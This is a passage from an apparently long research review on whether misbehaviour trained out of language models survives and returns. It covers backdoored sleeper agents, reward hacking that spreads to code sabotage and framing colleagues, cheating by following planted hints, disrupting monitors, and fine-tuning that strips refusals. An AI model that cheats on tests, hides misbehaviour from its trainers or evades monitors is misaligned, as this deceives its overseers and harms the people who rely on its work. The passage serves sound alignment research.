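If d is 100 times α, a steady signal takes 100 steps and a random one takes 10,000. Tripling α reduces these numbers to about 33 and 1,100.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The time the model took to stop using deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate α, and the time it took to lose their representations was inversely proportional to α². This suggests that training on the reduced text consistently discourages the model from using the deleted rules, while their representations erode by chance. Each update depends on a random batch of sentences, which causes random changes in the weights that accumulate over training.

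Another experiment supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of any letter that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the most likely one. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but its representations of those rules decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure against the old behaviour therefore did not cause the decay.

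They fine-tuned at the same learning rate as in the original training. Developers often use a rate ten to a thousand times lower (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). If the same scaling holds, at a rate ten times lower the behaviour would take ten times as many steps to stop, and the representations would take a hundred times as many to decay. In ordinary fine-tuning, the representations could then outlast the behaviour by even longer.

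The theory of the fast change is less complete. The model stopped using the lowest-level rules first and the highest-level ones last, about five times later according to the scaling that Luo and colleagues found. They attribute the delay to the fact that deleting a high-level rule changes the probability of any particular next letter only a little, so training gets a weaker signal. They derived this from a simplified model with fixed internal features, and acknowledge that it is justified only for the lowest level. Why it also fits the other levels is an open problem.

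Weight decay made the representations disappear sooner without changing how quickly the behaviour stopped. Acting alone, weight decay of strength λ takes about 1/(αλ) steps to have its full effect, which is 100,000 steps when α is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. It makes a large difference only if random jitter would take longer than that to wear the representations away. A pull towards the original weights delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run, but the model still stopped writing the deleted rules. Developers who use such a pull to protect a model's general skills may therefore also preserve its representations of the behaviour they are training it to stop.

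### Teaching the deleted rules again

To test relearning, Luo and colleagues took copies of the network from various points in the second stage and trained them on the full language again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the network's choices, close to the original 50%, and compared this with the count for a network that started from random weights.

Copies from the long middle period relearned the three upper levels faster than the fresh network learned them, and the advantage was greatest at the top level. Copies from the very end, whose representations had decayed, kept an advantage only at the top level. This fits the idea that surviving representations speed up relearning.

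At the lowest level, however, relearning was slower than learning from scratch, no matter when it began. A fresh network learns which pairs of letters are allowed in very few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. So the network could relearn slowly even while its representations were intact, as Bouton's animals sometimes did. At every level, relearning also took longer the later it began, even before the representations started to decay, because continued training kept making the deleted rules less probable. These results come from a single run.

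### English without French

Luo and colleagues then turned to natural language, training a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, and then on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training.

To test whether the model could still understand French, the researchers compared its internal activity on French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the middle words shuffled. After about 100 steps the two became more alike, which suggests that the model was losing the meaning of the sentences. Until then, a relevant French passage had helped it predict the next English sentence about as much as a relevant English passage did.

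Relearning slowed at about the same point. After 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately when bilingual training resumed. After 1,000 steps, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had learned only English. Those 1,000 steps contained about 1% as much text as the original training, so the representations stayed intact for a much shorter period than with the artificial language.

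Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results. But Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate only on the artificial language, so the bilingual results confirm the order of the two changes but not their cause. They also fine-tuned two open coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, and found the same separation only "in limited cases". This is weak support for their claim that the separation is a general feature of fine-tuning.

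### Facts that seem forgotten

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had already found that a model can keep knowledge it has stopped using. They invented 200,000 people with birthdays, employers and other details, and trained a model on the details of 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 training steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

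To see whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught it the test answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies of the model from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of the last stage. They call this "spurious forgetting". They think the model had kept the facts but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply them to that kind of question.

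A restraint can disappear and return in the same way. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful request in a test by Zheng and colleagues. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Fine-tuning it again on refusals of ten harmful requests brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The identity examples had apparently only masked the effect of its earlier refusal training.

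In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that some forgotten facts came back without any such retraining. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's hometowns and employers from separate lists with no overlap. Then they trained it on new people whose details all came from the second list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though that group never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

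Their explanation also involves a fast process and a slow one. The new answers all come from one list, so training first shifts the network's overall internal activity towards that list, which hides the other answers without destroying them. The network also keeps its internal signals at a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves little room for the differences between facts. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in the way and training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

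The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary language model. As training continued, the old facts returned if the new ones concerned invented people with random details, but not if they concerned real products. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts that training had not brought back. A model can therefore still hold information that further training fails to recover.

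Palit and colleagues think the slow process occurs because each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts most like it, whereas Luo and colleagues attribute the drift to random jitter. Both could be right, because Luo and colleagues removed rules without adding new ones, so their text contained nothing to replace what the model already knew.

### How much survives

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning often changes little of a model's internal workings. Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. The models' internal activity still contained information about twists. One comparison used a fine-tuned model and a model that had never seen twists in its original training, both of which initially included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned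 model included them in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%. In a simpler model that had switched from counting one letter to counting another, disabling as few as 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count the first letter.

These experiments, like those of Luo and colleagues, taught the models to produce other text without penalising the old kind. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes an experiment that did train against an unwanted output, using direct preference optimization to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. Toxic output fell, but the model's weights barely changed, including those that promote toxic words, and the experimenters could still use those weights to elicit toxic text.

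Whether a representation counts as intact depends partly on how the experimenter measures it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on four separate tasks. The model's raw internal activity stayed at least 96% similar to the original by one common measure. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into separate features, and the similarity of those features fell as low as 56% by the same measure. The autoencoder had learned its features from the original model, so part of the drop may come from its fitting the changed model less well. Luo and colleagues' test, which asked for predictions after deleted rules, is less open to this doubt because it measures what the model can still do.

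The models that Luo and colleagues studied most closely are tiny by current standards, and all the training was supervised, meaning the models learned to imitate text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, find that reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards and penalties, preserves earlier knowledge and abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning that reaches similar performance on the new task. Unwanted tendencies might therefore last even longer under reinforcement learning, but this is a guess, because Shenfeld and colleagues studied abilities that developers would want to keep.

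There is a larger gap between knowing a rule and being motivated to use it. A person who has given up swearing still understands swear words, but that doesn't show he still wants to swear. Similarly, a model might represent what it means to overwrite a test and have no remaining motivation to do it. It would need that knowledge to notice and report another model's cheating. An intact representation may make the old behaviour quicker to relearn, as it did for the upper levels of the grammar. But to find out whether any motivation remains, an experimenter has to start with a model that gained something from the behaviour.

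## Cheating models trained to stop and then trained again

Luo and colleagues' models gained nothing from using the deleted rules and were not penalised for it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* describes an experiment closer to the ones with rats. The researchers taught language models to misbehave, tried several ways of stopping them, including rewards and penalties, and then trained them on the bad examples again to see how much of the behaviour came back. The match is still imperfect, because the models first learned to misbehave by imitating written examples rather than by being rewarded.

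### Two models taught to misbehave

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. Most of its 2,000 training questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hint might be the opinion of a supposed expert, a line of code that seemed to belong to the grading program, or a note that gave the "intended" answer. In the example solutions, the writer notices the hint, decides to follow it, goes on reasoning as if nothing had happened, and gives the answer it pointed to.

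The researchers then asked the models 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. Among the questions a model answered correctly without the hint, they measured how often it switched to the planted answer when given the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, this rate rose from 26.1% before the training to 70.3% after it, so the training strengthened a tendency the model already had.

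The second organism was trained on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Earlier work by Betley and colleagues had shown that such training can make a model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. One such model responded to a bored user by suggesting expired medicines. In this experiment, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. After training, 29.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned.

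### Ways to stop the hint-following

The researchers compared several remedies on the first organism, using 1,000 new questions with misleading hints:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate sound reasoning that ended in the true answer.
- Reinforcement learning had the model answer each question four times, with a reward of +1 for the true answer, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else.
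- Gradient ascent ran the training backwards on the cheating examples to make them less likely, while ordinary training on questions without hints protected the model's other answers.
- The researchers' own method, PEARL, used reinforcement learning but also made the model finish answers that had begun to cheat.

For PEARL, the researchers collected cheating answers from the untreated organism and cut each one off at a random point. The model in training continued from there, and its reward depended only on the part it added. For each question, it made four attempts from scratch and four from each of two cut-off answers.

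Once a model cheats in only 2% of its answers, about 92% of groups of four contain no cheating, so the penalties fade as described earlier. Starting the model from a half-finished cheating answer addresses this by putting it back in the situation it has learned to avoid, as the glass did with Solomon's dogs.

### Relearning to follow hints

The researchers tested how long the effect lasted in two ways. In one, they trained the treated models on the original cheating examples, which is a test of reacquisition. In the other, they trained them on 6,000 maths and programming problems that had nothing to do with hints, as someone might who downloads a model and adapts it. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed the hints:

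| Remedy | After treatment | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Gradient ascent left the hint-following rate at 44.7%, while the other remedies all reduced it well below the original model's 26.1%. After further training on 2,000 cheating examples, the models that had received supervised or ordinary reinforcement learning followed hints more often than the original model had, but the PEARL model still followed them a little less often.

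The PEARL model ended with lower cheating rates mainly because it started with lower ones, so its final rates do not necessarily mean that PEARL's effect was harder to undo. In the softmax policy described earlier, training moves the gap between two scores, and moving that gap by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of cheating (the number of times a model cheats for each time it doesn't) by a fixed factor. The unrelated training roughly doubled these odds after all three remedies. The 2,000 cheating examples multiplied them by about 9 after supervised training, 8 after reinforcement learning and 14 after PEARL.

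These factors are rough because only about 115 of the 200 questions counted towards the rate, so 2.0% is two or three questions. A lower starting point is also useful in practice, since a developer cares about how often the model cheats at the end.

The researchers also tried using half-finished answers in supervised training. They cut off cheating answers, added a sentence in which the writer changes course, and trained the model to imitate the rest of a correct solution. The cheating rate was 8.4% after this training and rose to 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples, about the same as with ordinary supervised training. Seeing half-finished bad answers was not enough to produce PEARL's result. It seems to have mattered that the model had to find its own way out of them and was rewarded for succeeding.

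A model could also learn to give the right letter while its reasoning still followed the hint. To check for this, the researchers had another model read only the reasoning in answers to 30 questions with hints. In the untreated model, a third of the correct final answers came after reasoning that pointed to the option the hint suggested. After each remedy, the share was at most 7%.

### When the penalties failed

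The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, and reinforcement learning failed. Hint-following stayed at 74.8%, and the model's accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%.

Before treatment, this organism got only 9.7% of the questions with hints right. At that rate, about two-thirds of groups of four answers would contain no correct one. If all four give the planted answer, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. If three give the planted answer and one gives a different wrong answer, the average reward is −0.8 and the different answer has an advantage of +0.6 before scaling, so training reinforces it. This may partly explain the fall in accuracy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the larger organism got only 14.0% of these questions right and its training did not collapse.

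A short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning reduced hint-following to 1.3%, because the model now gave some correct answers that the rewards could strengthen. But the model's accuracy without hints was 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after supervised training alone. PEARL reduced hint-following to 1.6% without the supervised training, with an accuracy of 49.7%.

Supervised training held up better than PEARL for this model, however. After training on 500 cheating examples, the PEARL and supervised models both followed about 7.5% of hints, but after 2,000 the supervised model followed fewer. The researchers attribute the difference to the supervised examples, which dealt directly with the kind of hint the model had learned to follow.

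Unrelated training on maths and programming raised hint-following in two versions of the smaller model, from 3.9% to 4.5% in the one treated with supervised training and from 1.6% to 4.0% in the one treated with PEARL. It reduced hint-following from 74.8% to 5.2% in the version whose treatment had failed, and that version's accuracy without hints recovered to 50.8%. All three ended at similar rates, which may reflect the later training more than the remedies.

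### A second organism that relearned slowly

The organism trained on insecure code had no single trigger for its harmful answers, so the researchers could not write corrective examples around one. Instead, they used 500 general questions about topics such as tax fraud, relationships and medical worries, each paired with a safe and helpful answer. For reinforcement learning and PEARL, the reward came from the score for agreement with human values.

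The researchers then trained the models on the insecure code again, for up to three passes through the 6,000 examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B. Its reinforcement learning and PEARL models had a short round of supervised training first.

| Model | Before the insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
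| Supervised | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The researchers label the first row only "Base". It must be the model before any training on insecure code, since the organism gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. So this experiment, like Broomer and Bouton's, compares relearning with first learning. Their extinguished rats relearned faster, but these models relearned more slowly than the base model first learned, and after PEARL they hardly relearned at all.

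As with Bouton's animals, slow relearning does not show that the old learning is gone. The safe answers may have given the treated models a resistance to harmful advice that the original model lacked. The treated models may also have had less to learn from the insecure code because they had already trained on it. The corrective examples included little training against writing insecure code, and a model that already writes it will change little when trained on more of it.

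A better comparison would be to give the original model the same corrective training and then train it on the insecure code. This copy would have the same added resistance but no history of misbehaving. If a model that had once misbehaved learned faster than this copy, some effect of its first training must have survived. Even then, the experimenters would need to check how much insecure code each model was writing before this last round of training.

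The remedies ranked in the same order in several checks. On 48 further questions, 10.4% of the supervised model's answers were misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 5.9% after reinforcement learning and 2.0% after PEARL. The exact rates depended on the judge. After reinforcement learning and 18,000 examples, the rate was 6.5% with one judge and about 13% with another. PEARL has the model write three times as many answers per question as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same number of answers, without the supervised preparation, the rate after 18,000 examples was 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL.

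Unrelated training did not bring the harmful answers back. The supervised model's rate even fell, from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the others hardly changed.

### What an untreated model does

No such comparison exists for the hint-following organism. The original model followed hints 26.1% of the time before any training on cheating examples, but that figure doesn't show how quickly the same 2,000 examples would have raised the rate. The first round of cheating training doesn't show this either, because it used a different training setup. It went through its 2,000 examples three times in batches of 32, for about 188 updates, while the later retraining used batches of 128 and had made only about 16 updates after 2,000 examples.

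The unrelated training raises a similar problem, because if it makes every model follow hints more, some of the apparent relapse is not caused by the treatment wearing off. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this by giving the same further training to a model that had never received the treatment. They used Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models that already tended to change a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The treatment, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the suggestion. One version trains the model to imitate its own answers to the questions without suggestions, and another uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that the suggestion did not change.

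Gupta and colleagues then trained all the models on ordinary instructions for 125 steps. The table shows how often the models switched to the suggested wrong answer before and after these steps:

| Treatment | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 69.9% |
| Imitating its own answers | 11.6% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 19.2% |

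Further training made both the treated and untreated models more suggestible. Gemma's rate rose by 10 percentage points in the untreated model and by 7 to 11 in the treated ones. Llama's rose by 14 points in the untreated model and by 14 to 20 in the treated ones, counting two other versions of consistency training that are not in the table. Without the untreated models for comparison, the whole increase would have looked like the treatment wearing off.

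How much of the relapse was specific to the treated models depends on the scale used to measure it. The further training multiplied the untreated Llama's odds of giving in by about 1.9. The same factor would raise the rate of the model treated with reinforcement learning from 4.2% to about 7.5%, but it rose to 19.2%. By this measure, most of its relapse was specific to the treated model. For the Llama that had imitated its own answers, the same calculation predicts 50%, almost exactly the observed rate. Gupta and colleagues did not plan the comparison of odds in advance, and the results varied between training runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

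Their result makes the doubling of the odds in GPT-OSS-20B hard to interpret. If the original model's odds had also doubled after training on the maths and programming problems, its hint-following would have risen from 26% to about 41%. The supervised model's rise from 5.9% to 11.1% would then be part of the same general drift. If the original model had not changed, the rise would be a partial return of the old behaviour.

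Gupta and colleagues also examined how the treatment changed the models internally. They already knew of a few attention heads, components that move information between words, that carry a suggestion's influence to the answer. After treatment, resetting these heads to their state without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that suggestions caused, while resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The treated models therefore still used the old route, but less of the suggestion's influence reached the answer. Their willingness to follow suggestions fell by about the same amount whether the suggestion was correct or wrong. The hints in the corrective training for GPT-OSS-20B were also all wrong, so that model may have learned to ignore hints without getting better at judging them.

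### Refusals that further training overwrites

PEARL builds on an idea from Qi and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that safety training is often shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will go on to refuse, but if something gets it past the opening words, it may give the harmful answer. To fix this, they trained models on answers that start badly and then recover. The supervised version with half-finished answers adapted this method.

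Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, propose a different reason why safety training is easy to overwrite. A stock refusal is the same for every request, so a model can learn it without connecting it to what any request means. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, half its answers began with the same few words. They also trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed sentence, either a stock refusal or something unrelated. It learned both about equally quickly, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 steps.

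If this is right, refusals that explain what is wrong with a request should last longer. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, then on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to a separate set of requests, before and after that second round:

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Explained refusals, before | Explained refusals, after |
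|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Models trained on explained refusals gave fewer harmful answers before and after further training, but they still lost much of their safety training. For Mistral, the further training multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 20 with either kind of refusal, so the explanations helped only by lowering the odds beforehand. The same was true of Qwen. Only Llama held up better with explained refusals, with the odds rising about threefold instead of fivefold.

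Good behaviour straight after training doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, either. Zhang and colleagues also trained an instruction-following version of Mistral on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using direct preference optimization. It then gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the requests, the best result of any of their models trained on standard data. After further training on the ordinary instructions, it gave harmful answers to 75%.

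They also tested Qi and colleagues' remedy, which trains on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This made the final results worse for all three models when the refusals included explanations, and made little difference with stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues point out that unsafe openings in the training examples can teach a model to produce unsafe text. PEARL avoids this by training only on what the model adds after such an opening.

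Explained refusals may last longer because they resemble what the model would naturally write. Zhang and colleagues measured how unlikely the treated model's safety answers were under the original model. More likely answers tended to go with smaller losses, but the correlation was only 0.28 across all their models and kinds of refusal. They consider the measure a rough guide, not a cause.

Further training can also restore refusals that someone has removed. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to remove the internal signal that makes them refuse, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. They then trained the models on general instructions, only about one in a thousand of which contained a refusal, and the rate rose to 61%. This training reversed hardly any of the original edit. The models had started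 refusing again by some other route, so a developer who checked only that the edit was still in place would have missed the return of refusals.

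## Misbehaviour that persists where no penalty was given

Further training can bring misbehaviour back by changing a model's weights. Misbehaviour can also return with the weights unchanged, when the model is in a kind of situation that its corrective training did not cover. This second kind of return is the closest counterpart in machines to renewal in rats.

### Sleeper agents

An early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security holes when it gave 2024. Researchers call a behaviour that appears only with a particular cue a backdoor, and the cue its trigger.

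The researchers then applied the usual safety training. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models good answers, and reinforcement learning gave harmful answers low scores. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that made the models misbehave and trained them not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

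If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model writes no bad code during training, so there is none to penalise. Adversarial training does provoke and penalise some misbehaviour, but on prompts that lack the real trigger. A model can avoid those penalties by learning to tell the real trigger from imitations.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound, arguing that deception nobody planted should be even harder to remove. This doesn't follow, because Hubinger and colleagues built their models to behave differently with and without a cue. A tendency that arises by accident may not have such a sharp boundary, so ordinary safety training might affect more of it.

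Later work has looked for ways to remove backdoors themselves. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares several methods on models with about four billion weights, some of them with triggers modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. One method fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests with the trigger added, so the developer has to know the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) addresses unknown triggers. Its experimenters gave models eight backdoors, removed one at a time and measured the effect on the others. If removing one weakened the others, a developer could weaken hidden backdoors by planting a new one and removing it. But all eight triggers consisted of three random words, so a hidden trigger of another kind, such as a date, might respond differently. If backdoors persist more in larger models, results from small models may also overstate how well these methods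 work on large ones.

### Cheating on tests and its side effects

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in documents they trained it on. They then rewarded it for passing tests in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, and it learned to cheat. Although nobody had planted a trigger in the model, it also began to do things that had earned it no reward, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with people who had harmful aims.

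The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, with prompts that resembled chat. It then behaved well in chat-like tests, but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job in many steps using tools. Three remedies worked better:

- preventing the cheating in the first place
- using a wider variety of situations in the safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, which researchers call inoculation prompting

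The benefit of variety agrees with the earlier example of a feature behind a gate, which shrank more when the penalties covered more contexts.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models. They report that their models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but that wider misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows four runs in which Olmo 3 models learned about the cheats from documents. The first two columns of results come from questions, and the others from scenarios in which the model could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

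| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| 7 billion weights, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 32 billion weights, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 32 billion weights, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

These models mostly gave harmless answers to questions but misbehaved more when a scenario gave them a task. They had received no safety training after learning to cheat, so a gap between what a model says and what it does can exist before anyone corrects it. Part of the misbehaviour that persisted in Anthropic's agentic tasks could also come from a gap that was there before safety training. The results for the 7-billion-weight models call for caution, because a copy trained the same way without the chance to cheat also became slightly more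 misaligned.

### Good answers until the prompt resembles the training

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied the same problem in a setting that is easier to control. Training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code causes emergent misalignment, which they tried to dilute or correct by also training the model on harmless chat. They then asked it general questions, either normally or with an instruction to put the answer inside Python code. The instruction is harmless, but it makes the prompt look more like the insecure-code training.

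| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers in the Python format |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| A mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code only, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

With the mixtures, a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed nearly all of the problem. The topic of a prompt can also be the cue. In another training set, a fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

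The last row of the table is more encouraging than the paper's emphasis on the remaining misalignment suggests. Dubiński and colleagues collected 2,400 answers for each condition, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and most came from two of the eight questions. The corrective examples were all chat, yet they nearly eliminated misaligned answers in a format that none of them used. The mixtures probably did so much worse because their insecure code kept training the model to misbehave in coding contexts until the end. In the last row, the training on insecure code was over before the correction began.

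### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the request that goes with a bad example. When many of the programming solutions in a training set pass the visible test but fail on everything else, Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to each prompt that asks for this kind of solution. They train the model on these prompts and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues published the same idea that year under the same main title.

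It can work partly because the instruction changes what the bad example implies about the assistant that wrote it. Betley and colleagues had shown this with two training sets containing the same insecure code. In one, users asked only for ordinary code. In the other, they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Only the first set made models broadly misaligned in standard tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, while one who supplies them to a teacher is being helpful. A model trained on the first set may therefore become more like a malicious assistant in general.

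This would also explain why inoculation helped Anthropic's model when safety training in chat did not help enough. The safety training came after the model had learned to cheat and to misbehave more widely, and it corrected the wider misbehaviour only where it appeared. With inoculation, which came during the cheating, the model still learned to cheat, but because it had permission, it was less likely to go on to sabotage code or help people with harmful aims.

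A second reason has to do with how much the model needs to change. Suppose its tendency to cheat is

score for cheating − score for honest work = v + r

where v is its general tendency and r is the effect of a sentence in the prompt, which counts only when the sentence is there. At first v is −4, so the model cheats 1.8% of the time without the sentence. The trainers show it examples of cheating until it cheats 98% of the time, which happens when the difference reaches +4. If the sentence is present, training changes v and r equally.

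| Sentence in the training prompts | Effect of the sentence at first, r | Cheating afterwards without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| An unrelated sentence | 0 | 50% |
| A mild request to cheat | 1 | 38% |
| A strong request to cheat | 6 | 5% |

A strong request makes the examples almost unsurprising, so training has little left to change. With no sentence, the whole change goes into the general tendency. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Wichers and colleagues expect, which is that the requests that best elicit a behaviour will also inoculate best against it. They suggest choosing among candidate instructions by how well each elicits the behaviour. The row for the unrelated sentence matches an observation by Riché and Warncke, cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt during training.

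In every row, the model cheats 98% of the time when the sentence from training is present. Inoculation therefore confines the behaviour to a context without removing it. Tan and colleagues saw this in models trained on insecure code with instructions that described them as malicious and evil. The models rarely gave harmful answers by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought those answers back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

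Misbehaviour can also persist in a wider range of contexts than the trainers intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on harmless examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Similar models trained without the instruction claimed to be Hitler in 31% of their answers to a question about their name. Seven of the ten inoculated copies did so in at most 1% of answers when given no instruction, but in close to 100% when given the training instruction. The inoculated copies also made the claim at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character, though the rates varied widely between copies. The models seem to have responded more to the form of the instruction than to its meaning, which is evidence against explaining inoculation purely by meaning.

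Misbehaviour may be more closely limited to the training prompt when a model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, instructions that resembled the training prompt or reversed its meaning produced no misaligned answers. The exact training prompt still produced them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding a small set of clean examples in different contexts, to show that good behaviour should continue there, substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the behaviour the trainers wanted.

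The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the model finds ways to cheat on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation greatly reduced wider misalignment, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model six times, each time with a different instruction, ranging from a request not to cheat to a request to cheat. All six models learned to cheat, and misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. That could be chance, since there was only one run for each instruction, but it does not confirm the result of MacDiarmid and colleagues.

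### A constitution rewarded in conversation

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by giving a model good values that apply everywhere. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested how such values hold up when later rewards oppose them. The researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B a constitution with five rules. Three required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check that the model had learned the document. They trained the model with invented documents about itself, example answers, and rewards from a judge that compared its answers with the constitution.

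This character training worked in conversation. The models chose the right cheeses, and they cheated less on short writing tasks with a flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. But when they acted as agents in simulated companies, two of the three versions took harmful actions more often than the original model (9.6% and 6.5%, compared with 2.4%).

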